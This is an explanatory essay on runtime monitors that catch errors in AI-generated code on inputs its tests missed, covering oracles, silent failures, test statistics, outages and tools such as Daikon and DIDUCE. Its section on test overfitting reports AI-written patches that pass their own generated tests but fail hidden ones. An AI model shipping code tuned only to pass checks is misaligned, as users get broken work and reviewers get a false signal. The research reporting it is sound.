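# Runtime monitors for AI-generated code on inputs its tests did not cover

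## What a runtime monitor checks, and what counts as an anomaly

A runtime monitor is a separate check that observes a program while it runs and reports departures from a rule or a learned pattern. Engineers already attach such monitors to databases and file systems, and they can do the same with generated code, meaning code that an AI model wrote, whether or not a person reviewed it. Someone usually runs generated code on a set of inputs before release. Its testing distribution consists of those inputs, their frequencies and the operating conditions at the time. After release, the code also receives novel inputs, of a kind the testing distribution did not contain, and nobody has checked what it does with them.

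Suppose a meteorologist asks an AI model for a script that averages hourly temperature readings. Three weather stations each deliver one file a day with 24 readings, so the script reads 72 numbers and prints one daily mean. Plausible readings at these stations lie between −40 and 60 °C. The script gives correct answers on a few files from last spring, then runs unattended every night.

### Tests and oracles

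*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, the means of deciding whether the output is correct. In its example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year returns false for 1900. This is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the tester has to learn this from somewhere other than the function. A tester can likewise check the temperature script with a small file of three readings, 10, 12 and 14, after working out by hand that their mean is 12.

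No such answer exists for tonight's 72 readings. If anyone already had the correct mean, they would not need the script. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they regard it as out of reach in all but trivial cases. Khurana (2026) starts from the same position in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, which describes a system in which AI agents write and run data pipelines. He assumes that no oracle is available during execution and does not guarantee that the results are semantically correct.

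Without the exact answer, a monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. Testers have long used checks of this kind, and several would work on the nightly run. An assertion states a condition that the output must meet, such as that the mean must lie between the lowest and highest readings. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs of two related runs must compare. For example, reading the files in a different order must not change the mean. Differential testing compares two programs that should produce the same output, such as the script and a second one written by another programmer. All of these checks can miss errors. For example, a script that printed the median by mistake would pass both the assertion and the metamorphic relation.

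Barr and colleagues define two ideal properties of an oracle, soundness and completeness, which also apply to monitors. D(a) means "the monitor accepts run a", and G(a) means "run a is right". The monitor is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that every run it accepts is right, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts every run that is right. An unsound monitor misses some wrong runs, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Either property is easy to get alone, since a monitor that rejects every run is sound and one that accepts every run is complete. Barr and colleagues hold that oracles cannot in general have both.

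### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. Suppose the stations' loggers write −999 when a sensor gives no reading. A fault is the cause of an error, here the lack of an instruction in the script to skip that number. An error is the wrong internal state that follows, here a running total that includes −999. A failure is a departure from correct service that reaches the user, here a wrong mean on the printout.

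A fault can stay dormant for years. This one has no effect until a file contains −999, so if the spring files were complete, no test on them could have exposed it. An error can also disappear because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it, so a monitor on internal values will sometimes flag an error that would never have caused a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, and they allow that the written specification may be faulty. This matters for generated code, where the specification is often a few sentences in a prompt. The meteorologist never mentioned missing readings, so a script that adds −999 to the total arguably does exactly what the request said. This is still misbehaviour, which means anything the code does that its users did not want, whether or not it looks unusual.

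Some failures produce no crash or error message. In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) sampled failure reports from nine widely used distributed systems. On average, 39% of the failures were silent, meaning that the system broke its own guarantees but kept operating and gave no error signal. The share ranged from 20% to 57% between systems. These systems are ordinary software, mature and heavily tested, so the figure is only a hint of how common silent failures are in generated code. Counts of errors in generated code can leave out silent failures. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), for example, covers 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven language models, but its analysis excludes incorrect outputs.

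### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can check a program's inputs, intermediate values, or outputs. The missing-reading code shows why the position matters. Suppose 71 of the night's readings are 10 °C and the last is −999. The script computes (71 × 10 − 999) / 72 and prints −4.0 °C. A value-range monitor checks whether single values lie within a permitted or previously observed set. If it permits −40 to 60, it accepts −4.0 at the output but flags −999 at the input, before the script computes the average.

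Output checks can catch errors even when the input is valid. Suppose all 72 readings are 10 °C, but the script divides their sum by 24 and prints a mean of 30 °C. That value is within the plausible range, but a mean cannot exceed the largest reading, so a check that compares the two will fire. Intermediate checks help when the script opens only two of the three files. The readings and the mean may all be plausible, but the count of readings between loading and averaging is 48 instead of 72. A monitor that checks counts, columns, missing values or the order of steps is a structural monitor.

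Whether a monitor can act in time depends on when it runs as well as where it is placed. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) separates online monitors, which check a program as it executes, from offline monitors, which check a recorded trace afterwards. An offline monitor can examine the whole run at once, but the meteorologist may already have the number by then. An online monitor at the input or an intermediate step can act before the program produces any output, provided the program waits for the result of the check. If the monitor is at the output, something has to hold back the finished mean until the check is complete.

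### Anomaly and misbehaviour

An anomaly is an observation that departs from a monitor's model of normal, whether or not anything is wrong. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to deviate markedly from the others around it. They point out that this definition leaves open how to measure distance and what threshold a deviation must reach to count as marked. Barr and colleagues note that behaviour abnormal in one system may be normal in another, and that even a crash can be the desired result in a tool for finding crashes.

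For example, a monitor might check only the script's printed daily mean and treat any value from 4 to 32 °C as normal. Those were the lowest and highest means in the script's first year, when every result was correct.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The output looks normal** | On a mild day all 72 readings arrive and the script prints 10 °C. | On the same mild day one station switches to Fahrenheit and sends 50 for every 10 °C. The script prints 23.3 °C. |
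| **The output looks unusual** | A heatwave brings a true mean of 38 °C, six degrees above any earlier day. | One station's sensor fails and its file holds nothing but −999. The script prints −326 °C. |

The monitor correctly flags the broken sensor, but it also flags the heatwave, which is a false alarm. It misses the Fahrenheit file, which is harder to detect because the wrong mean is an ordinary temperature. There are some failures of this kind that no monitor can detect the first time they occur.

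Few studies test monitors on generated code itself. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) maps the research that joins runtime monitoring to language models, which mainly uses models to help write specifications or monitors the models' own behaviour. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that write and run data analyses. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines 580 runs from three benchmarks in which an existing agent, DS-STAR, scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. That is 70% of the failed runs and 38% of all 1,054 tasks.

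In one run, the task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent's code merged them without a rule for pairing the rows, so it matched every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. That table would pass a check on data types or missing values but fail a check that expected five rows. Whether an output looks normal depends partly on what someone chose to measure, and a better choice catches some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

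Runtime checks do not catch every silent error. Yan and colleagues built a runtime called RADAR that checks an agent's operations as it works. RADAR left 289 silent errors, compared with 377 on the same tasks when validation was switched off, so the checks and the revisions they prompted seem to account for a good part of RADAR's improvement. The improvement varied greatly by type of error. Wrong transformations, or mishandled data operations, fell from 12.4% of delivered results under DS-STAR to 3.7% under RADAR, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. That may be because an analysis of the wrong subset of the data can still produce a well-formed table. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a database query that runs without errors but groups by the wrong key.

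### Specified and learned monitors

A monitor whose rule comes from past runs, like the 4-to-32 rule, is a learned monitor. A specified monitor uses a rule that someone wrote from the program's purpose, such as the plausible range of −40 to 60 °C or the requirement of 72 readings. The two kinds make different mistakes. The specified range correctly lets the heatwave through, but it also lets through a Fahrenheit reading of 50. A learned monitor on that station's input, where no reading had ever passed 39, would flag the 50.

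Daikon, a tool that Barr and colleagues discuss at some length, shows how the learning can work. It starts from a set I of candidate invariants. An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a given point, for example "the count equals 72". Daikon runs the program n times and discards every candidate that some run violates:

I_n = { x ∈ I : x held in runs 1, …, n }

The survivors are likely invariants, which have held in all runs so far. From run n + 1 onward, a monitor can fire whenever a run breaks one of them. If the earlier runs were few or similar, I_n also contains regularities that held only by accident, and people often fail to recognize these. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which users misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

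A worse problem arises when the history contains misbehaviour. If one station had sent Fahrenheit from the first night, readings of 50 would be part of the learned pattern, and the monitor might well fire on the day someone repaired the station. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle treating existing code as correct will catch later changes but miss any bug already present. Salehi and colleagues distinguish novelty detection, which assumes that all the training examples are normal, from anomaly detection, which has to allow for some bad ones. A log of past runs from generated code calls for anomaly detection unless somebody has checked the outputs.

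Some monitors fall between specified and learned. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn existing tests into runtime checkers, so the rules are inferred, but from assertions that express what developers intended. From 400 tests of four established Java systems, it produced 334 checkers, 300 of which were correct when run against held-out tests. In the paper's example, a made-up bug in ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, causes a method that should list an object's children to always return an empty set. ZooKeeper's own test suite does not detect the bug. A range check would not detect it either, because an empty set is also a legal value. To detect it, a checker needs to keep its own running count of the children.

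### Blocking and alerting

A blocking monitor and an alerting monitor can use the same rule, but a blocking monitor can hold an output before anyone receives it, while an alerting monitor only raises a warning. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) makes the same distinction between runtime verification, in which monitors flag violations without intervening in the program, and runtime enforcement, in which they counter incorrect behaviour before it happens.

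Many research systems only raise alerts. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, built checkers for large distributed systems that caught 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures, with a median detection time of 0.188 seconds. The checkers send alerts and diagnostic clues to human operators but never restart or stop anything. Khurana's monitor for generated pipelines has a wider range of responses: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. It applies configurable thresholds to signs such as a sudden rise in missing values. One failure Khurana considers is a filter that drops 95% of the rows without raising an exception. This is often a bug, but a filter for a rare disease should drop nearly all rows.

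Yan and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by having RADAR block a query only on firm evidence. Suppose an agent's query filters a table for the country "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query before execution. If it has only a preview of the column, it lets the query run. When a filtered query returns no rows, RADAR adds diagnostics to the result and lets the agent decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

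## Why new inputs tend to appear first in production

A runtime monitor is useful only if released code meets inputs that nobody tried beforehand. There are four reasons to expect this. Tests are few compared with the inputs that come later, and they often leave out whole kinds of input. Developers revise code until it passes its tests, which removes only the faults those tests can expose. Ordinary conditions also combine in far more ways than anyone can try. Only the point about revision has direct evidence from generated code. The other reasons rest on arithmetic or on evidence from ordinary software, but none of them depends on who or what wrote the program.

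### Rare inputs and small samples

Take a class of inputs that the code handles wrongly and that makes up a share p of everything it receives. If each test is an independent random draw from the same stream of inputs, one test misses the class with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a class makes up one in 100,000 inputs, the probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.99999^1000, or about 99%, so the code will almost certainly pass even if it mishandles the class. If the code then handles a million inputs a day, about ten of them will belong to the class, and the chance of getting through the first day without one is roughly 1 in 22,000.

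The same formula limits what can be concluded from tests that all pass. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

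| Tests, all passed | Chance that they all miss a class of 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that bound, with a million inputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

Much generated code runs far less often than that. The meteorologist's script runs once a night, so a problem that affects one night in 1,000 would take nearly three years to appear, on average. Even if the meteorologist ran the script on a full year of archived files and checked every mean by hand, 365 correct results would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.8%, or about three bad nights a year.

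Testers rarely draw inputs at random. A tester who knows that loggers write −999 for a missing reading can include that value from the start, instead of waiting months for one to arrive. The calculation therefore overstates the chance that tests will miss a problem somebody has thought of. It can greatly understate that chance for other problems, which may have no chance of appearing in a hand-picked set.

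In reliability engineering, an operational profile lists the kinds of input and operating conditions a program encounters in use, with a probability for each. If testers draw their tests from the profile, failures occur about as often as users would see them, and the rule of three applies. Tests chosen for their difficulty usually expose more faults for the same effort, but testers can infer little about the failure rate in use from the number that pass. Testers have to guess the first profile for a new script because it has no record of use.

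### Estimating what is still unseen

Nobody knows p for a class that has never appeared. The Good–Turing estimate gets around this by counting the kinds of input that have appeared exactly once. If there are f₁ of them among n inputs, the probability that the next input is of an unseen kind is about

f₁ / n

A kind of input that has appeared only once was new at the time, so a large number of such kinds suggests that more are still to come. Suppose the meteorologist sorts 200 archived nights by the pattern of their files, such as complete, one reading missing or one hour repeated, and finds four patterns that occurred on only one night each. The estimated chance that the next night has a new pattern is then 4/200, or 2%, which is about one new pattern every 50 nights.

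*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of test inputs. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and treated each path through the library's code as a separate kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million, and no input had crashed the library.

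*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that two inputs can follow the same path when only one of them exposes an error. Böhme allows for this by counting a crash on a path already seen as a new kind. As long as no crash has occurred, the estimate is then also an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will cause one.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a fuzzer that finds nothing, however long it runs, gives no confidence that there is nothing to find. His bound limits only how often crashes would occur among the inputs that the fuzzer generates, so a crashing input may still exist. He also notes that the statistics hold only for inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files. If users send images of a kind that AFL would practically never produce, the figure of 7 in a million does not apply to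 those images.

Predictions can also fail within the fuzzer's own range, because AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Ten minutes into the run, a related formula predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the library's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it had executed 83.3%.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

The calculations so far assume that testing and use draw on the same inputs. If a class of inputs makes up a different share of the tests, q, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − q)^n. When q is zero, this chance is 1 for every n, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

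The meteorologist tested the script on files from last spring. If the script drops minus signs but those files contain no readings below zero, it would give correct results on them and on ten thousand more spring files without such readings. On the first frosty night, it would turn −5 °C into 5 °C. Other inputs do not exist yet at the time of testing, such as files from a station that later switches to Fahrenheit.

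The faulty update that crashed Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 is a large-scale example. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a feature, added that February, that compares activity on the computer with a set of matching rules. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that supplied its input provided only 20 values. A rule could require a particular pattern in a field or use a wildcard, which accepts anything. All 12 fixed cases in the automated tests had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the tests never required the program to read the missing value.

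The wildcard kept the faulty step from running during the tests, even though it looks thorough because it matches every possible value. Repeating the 12 cases would not have revealed the fault. A separate validation tool examined each new set of rules, but it was also based on the assumption that the program would receive 21 values.

Successful use in production was no better evidence. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the company released the first rules on 5 March and three more updates in April, and all worked as expected. These rules also had a wildcard in the 21st field. On 19 July, four and a half months after the first release, a routine update included a rule with a specific pattern there instead. This new input made the program try to read a 21st value, go past the end of its list in memory and crash Windows.

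### Code revised until its tests pass

When a test fails, developers usually change the code and run the tests again, and many AI coding systems do the same automatically. Once every test passes, the tests cannot expose any of the faults that remain. The rule of three also no longer applies to them, because the developer would have kept revising until there were no failures, whatever the true failure rate. A fair estimate of that rate needs tests that were not used to revise the code.

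Researchers call this problem test overfitting, and they saw it in automatic program repair before language models became the usual way to do it. *Automatic Programming* (2024) gives the example of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides and fails a test on the sides 2, 3 and 2. A repair tool could make that test pass by adding a special case for those three numbers, but the program would still get 5, 7 and 5 wrong. Most automatic repairs used to overfit in this way. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of repairs overfitted their tests, and another in which 92% to 98% did.

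*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured the effect in code written by language models, using 449 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the problem description, both with the same language model. The researchers then ran the patches on older tests of existing functions and on tests the projects' developers had written when they solved the problems themselves. Neither system had seen the developers' tests.

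With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the other tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated test and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the others. Both models are old, so the rates may well differ for current ones. Some of the failures reflect poor generated tests more than narrow code, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

They next took the 220 problems on which Claude's patch had failed the generated test and let the model revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 new passes, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests, about three times the failure rate among patches that had passed straight away. Revision is probably not the only cause, because problems where the first attempt fails are likely to be harder. The net gain from revision was only five problems. The revised versions solved eight,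 but the original patch had already solved one of those, and revision broke two patches that had been right.

One case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation when they should have used JSON, a common data format. The generated test checked a single value, and the revised patch displayed it correctly. The hidden test also included a value that JSON cannot express, which the developers still wanted shown in Python's notation. The patch instead displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The data would have seemed to be missing, and the user would have seen no error message.

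Ahmed and colleagues also measured how much of the changed code the generated tests executed. The median was 100% for Claude's correct patches and below 80% for the overfitted ones. This fits the idea that the remaining faults lie in code the tests did not reach, although the averages were close, at 95% and 90%. Better tests reduced the problem, but when Claude revised its code against the developers' own tests, 5.8% of the patches that passed still broke something else.

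### Ordinary conditions in combination

Some faults occur only when several conditions, each harmless alone, are present at once. Ten conditions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Testers can run far fewer tests if they cover only pairs of conditions. For 20 conditions, eight well-chosen tests include every combination of settings for every pair. Those tests can still miss a fault that requires three conditions together.

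Combinations of conditions are also rare in use, so they can take a long time to appear. If three independent conditions each hold 5% of the time, all three coincide 0.0125% of the time, or a little over an hour a year. Correlated conditions, such as a breakdown in one system and heavy traffic on its backup, coincide more often.

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes for up to a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage affected 74 countries. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a fix for the gateway servers in front of many of its services. The fix contained a defect that, under certain loads, made processes on a server compete for the same lock, which lets only one process use a resource at a time. The waiting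 exhausted the server's processor and memory.

The company began deploying the fix in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, but load tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer. The mix of traffic in the laboratory also differed from that in production. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic failover moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers stopped responding. Their load moved to other servers, which failed in the same way, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

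The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the daily peak were together within normal operating limits, and would have done no harm without the defect. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary version attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. On either account, the novel input was a combination of routine events. Perhaps no single request looked unusual, in which case a monitor that checked requests one at a time would have detected nothing. The monitor that did detect a rise in problems tracked users' connections as a whole. It detected the rise at 16:03 UTC, 17 minutes before the time Microsoft gives for the start of the incident.

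The two incidents show that large companies with elaborate release procedures can miss a fault for months when the conditions that trigger it are absent. Neither incident is evidence about AI-written code, and they cannot show how common such failures are, because a fault that testers catch in time does not lead to a public report.

### Methods that bring exposure forward

These could reasonably be seen as failures of testing, since better testing might have found the inputs earlier. Several methods do expose code to some of these inputs before release, or at a point where failures do less damage.

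Fuzzing makes up for the small number of tests by generating many more inputs. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was already generating about ten trillion inputs a day in 2018, for more than 50 projects. At that volume, a class of inputs that makes up one in 100,000 appears often, provided the fuzzer produces it at about that rate. Fuzzers usually detect a failure by a crash or an illegal use of memory, so fuzzing could have caught the CrowdStrike fault if the fuzzer had varied the 21st field. CrowdStrike has since fuzzed that feature. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss a temperature script that prints the wrong mean, because the script does not crash.

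Property-based testing uses a tool to search for inputs that break an assertion, such as that the mean must lie between the lowest and highest readings. The tool would soon find the lost minus sign, because a file full of −5s would produce a mean of 5, which is above every reading. It would probably also try an empty file, which makes a careless script divide by zero. But somebody still has to know that −999 means "no reading", because the tool could generate that value any number of times without breaking the assertion. −999 would count as the lowest reading, and the mean cannot fall below the lowest reading.

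Developers can replay traffic by running recorded production inputs through the code before they release it. This brings the tests close to the operational profile, including odd inputs that nobody would have invented. A year of archived station files would include frost, and would reveal the lost minus sign if somebody compared the results with correct ones. An older version of the program can supply correct results, but a newly generated script often has no older version. A recording also cannot contain changes that happen after it was made. It doesn't reproduce the operating conditions either, unless developers replay it at full volume on the same kind of machine, and Microsoft's load tests fell short on this point.

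In shadow running, the new code processes live inputs alongside the existing system, but nobody receives its output. Novel inputs still appear first in production, but a wrong answer does no harm during the shadow run. Comparing the two systems' outputs is itself a form of runtime monitoring. The protection ends when the shadow run does, and a month's run in summer would not include any frost. The new code also needs a realistic load, because a shadow copy that receives only a small sample of the traffic would not reveal a defect that appears only when servers are busy.

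In a staged release, a few users or machines get the new code first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a failure reaches. The chance that a stage reveals a failure depends on the stage's size and length. A stage that receives 1% of a million daily inputs handles 70,000 in a week, which gives it an even chance of receiving a type of input that occurs once in 100,000. A small first stage would have revealed the fault in the CrowdStrike update in much less than a week and spared most customers, because a computer that received the update crashed at the next relevant message from the operating system. CrowdStrike introduced staged deployment for this type of update after the incident.

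Microsoft deployed the fix containing the defect in stages over several weeks in the summer, and every stage succeeded because the conditions that triggered the defect did not occur. A longer trial on a few servers might not have helped either, since the failure depended on the load on the whole gateway and how much of its capacity was missing. By November the last stage was long over, and only a check that was still running could detect that anything had changed. Microsoft says that its rollback procedures and feature flags, which switch individual changes off, could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Its engineers had to write a new update and install it on one group of servers after another.

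## Value-range monitors

A value-range monitor takes almost no computation to run on every input, so it can stay in place long after release. The errors it catches depend mostly on where its limits come from.

### Limits written in advance

*CPSLint* (2025) describes a small language for checking sensor data from industrial machines. In one example, the valid range for a voltage column is 4.9 to 5.1. An engineer can write such a limit before the first reading arrives because it doesn't depend on past data. In Khurana's system for generated pipelines, an AI agent instead writes a contract for each processing step, which can include a permitted range for a column.

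Written limits are often too loose. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026) describes AI agents that write rules for a dataset and another agent that reviews them. One rule required only that a value be above 0. The reviewing agent objected that this was too generic, because the values in the data ran from 250 to 18,424. The rule would not catch a program that mistakenly divided one of those values by 100, since the result would still be above 0.

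In February 2026, an error in a price feed left Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, with about $1.8 million of bad debt. Moonwell uses price feeds to value the tokens that borrowers put up as security. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell developer and Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote a change to the feed for cbETH, a token that represents deposited ether. The new code reported the token's exchange rate against ether as if it were a price in dollars, so the feed gave $1.12 when the market price was around $2,200. Borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH in forced sales.

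A check for a positive price would have accepted the incorrect $1.12 price, but a monitor that rejected any price below half the previous one would have blocked it. The monitor would have had to check the calculation's output, because the input exchange rate was correct. The case is weak evidence about AI models in particular. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake.

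### Limits learned from runs

Daikon, which proposes properties and discards those that any run violates, can learn ranges as well as other invariants. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues tested it on a short program that sums an array, using 100 random arrays, each with 7 to 13 numbers between −100 and 100. Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also reported that the length of the array lies between 7 and 13.

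The limits on length describe only the test inputs, since the program can also add up 14 numbers. A monitor that enforced them would raise a false alarm on the first array of 14 numbers. When Ernst and colleagues ran the program on arrays with more varied lengths, Daikon no longer reported these limits at the program's entry, only that the length is at least 0.

Daikon reports an observed minimum or maximum as a limit only in two cases. Either the values near it are about as common as the others, which suggests that the distribution stops there, or the extreme value itself is unusually common, as when an instrument records everything above its maximum as the maximum. Which limits Daikon reports still depends partly on chance. With those 100 arrays, it found the lower limit of −100 for the elements on entry but missed the upper limit of 100. With another 100 arrays from the same distribution,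 it found both.

### DIDUCE, step by step

Daikon analyses recorded runs after they finish. Hangal and Lam (2002), in *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection*, introduced DIDUCE, a tool that learns and checks while a Java program runs. They built it to debug software long before language models wrote code. Its method is simple enough to work through by hand.

DIDUCE attaches a check to each place where the program reads or writes stored data or calls a procedure. For each value it tracks there, it keeps two integers, V and M. V is the first value that occurred, and M is a bit mask in which a 1 means that the corresponding binary digit of the tracked value has never changed.

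1. When the first value W arrives, DIDUCE sets V to W and every digit of M to 1.
2. For each later value W′, it calculates W′ XOR V, which has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ.
3. It reports a violation if (W′ XOR V) AND M ≠ 0, meaning that a digit has changed for the first time.
4. It then relaxes the mask by setting M to M AND NOT (W′ XOR V), so that the digit may vary from now on.

Suppose a variable has only ever been 0 or 1 and then becomes 2. Four binary digits are enough to show what happens.

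| New value | W′ XOR V | M before | Violation? | M after | Values now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0000), the first | – | – | – | 1111 | 0 |
| 1 (0001) | 0001 | 1111 | Yes | 1110 | 0, 1 |
| 2 (0010) | 0010 | 1110 | Yes | 1100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 (0011) | 0011 | 1100 | No | 1100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The monitor accepts 3 without a warning, although 3 had never occurred. This is because its last two binary digits had each already varied, and the mask does not record which combinations of digits have appeared together.

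DIDUCE attaches a confidence to each mask, so that users can look at the most surprising violations first:

confidence = number of evaluations / number of values accepted

A mask with n digits equal to 0 accepts 2ⁿ values. After four million evaluations in which the variable was always 0 or 1, the confidence is 4,000,000 / 2, or two million. If the variable then becomes 2, the mask accepts four values and the confidence drops to about one million. DIDUCE reports this drop with the violation. After only 20 such evaluations, the drop would be about five.

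The mask takes up little memory, but it can widen quickly. Suppose DIDUCE tracked a station's temperature in whole degrees. (By default it ignores numbers with a fractional part.) The first reading is 15, or 01111 in binary, and the next is 16, or 10000. All five digits have changed, so the mask now accepts every whole number from 0 to 31. Computers usually store −1 as a row of 1s, so the first reading of −1 changes all the remaining digits. The mask then accepts every whole number, including −999, and the check can no longer detect a bad reading.

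In training mode, DIDUCE relaxes the masks silently, so it later accepts any bad values that occurred during training. In checking mode, it reports each violation and then relaxes the mask, so it warns about a given value, such as −999, only once, even if nobody acts on the warning.

### What DIDUCE found

Hangal and Lam tried DIDUCE on four Java programs. The most instructive was a simulator that Sun Microsystems engineers used to compare computer memory designs. It output the number of clock cycles a program would take, which nobody had an obvious way to check. The engineers considered the simulator fairly stable and were already basing design decisions on its results.

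One variable in the simulator recorded whether a slot in fast memory was empty (0), occupied (1) or pending (2). The code searched for a slot with status 0, when it should have accepted 0 or 2. Status 2 was so rare there that it first occurred after almost an hour at normal speed. DIDUCE slowed the program, so its warning came about 332 minutes into the run. The drop in confidence was over one million, the largest of the run, and the programmer recognised the mistake as soon as he read the report.

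DIDUCE found one other bug in the simulator that nothing else had detected, and helped to trace three more. In the other three programs, it led the programmers to the cause of a failure they already knew about. One cause was in a widely distributed Java library for secure connections. A call that reads data had returned 74 bytes in every successful run but a different number in the run that failed. The library's developer had wrongly assumed that the call always fills the space it is given. Learned limits can check assumptions like this one, which developers don't know they are making. Hangal and Lam point out that a developer with this misunderstanding would never have written a check on the number.

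Most of the warnings did not point to errors. The run that exposed the status bug produced 710 violations, not counting code that ran for the first time. The confidence fell by more than 100 in 40 of them, and only the status bug turned out to be an error. The programmer still found many of the others useful because they showed him rare situations he had to think through.

The noise also hid a real error. A variable in another part of the simulator held the simulated time, which should only increase. DIDUCE warned the first time the variable decreased, but nobody noticed the warning because it came early in the run, when warnings were frequent. Someone found the bug later by other means.

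DIDUCE made the programs run about 6 to 20 times slower. Hangal and Lam hoped to reduce this slowdown so that the tool could monitor software in everyday use. The slowdown comes from checking thousands of places in a program, so a nightly script that checks 72 readings and one mean would hardly slow down.

### Recent successors

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to the software that trains neural networks. Their tool, TrainCheck, infers invariants automatically and checks them during training. The University of Michigan (2025) reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 silent errors, while monitors that tracked only high-level signals detected two. TrainCheck's false alarms followed recognisable patterns, which made them fairly easy to dismiss.

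Daikon generates candidate invariants from a fixed list of forms, such as "x lies between a and b". Oca, the tool from *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026), instead uses a language model to propose candidates from the source code. These are properties that should hold at the start and end of each procedure. Like Daikon, Oca then checks the candidates against the program's test runs.

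Two reviewers examined 50 surviving invariants from Daikon and 50 from Oca without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged that 38 of Daikon's had held only by accident, compared with 9 of Oca's. In a monitor, each accidental invariant could raise a false alarm when a novel input arrives. Oca probably does better because its model reads the code. The model can infer from a procedure's name and text that a length may be any whole number from 0 up, even if the tests used only lengths from 7 to 13.

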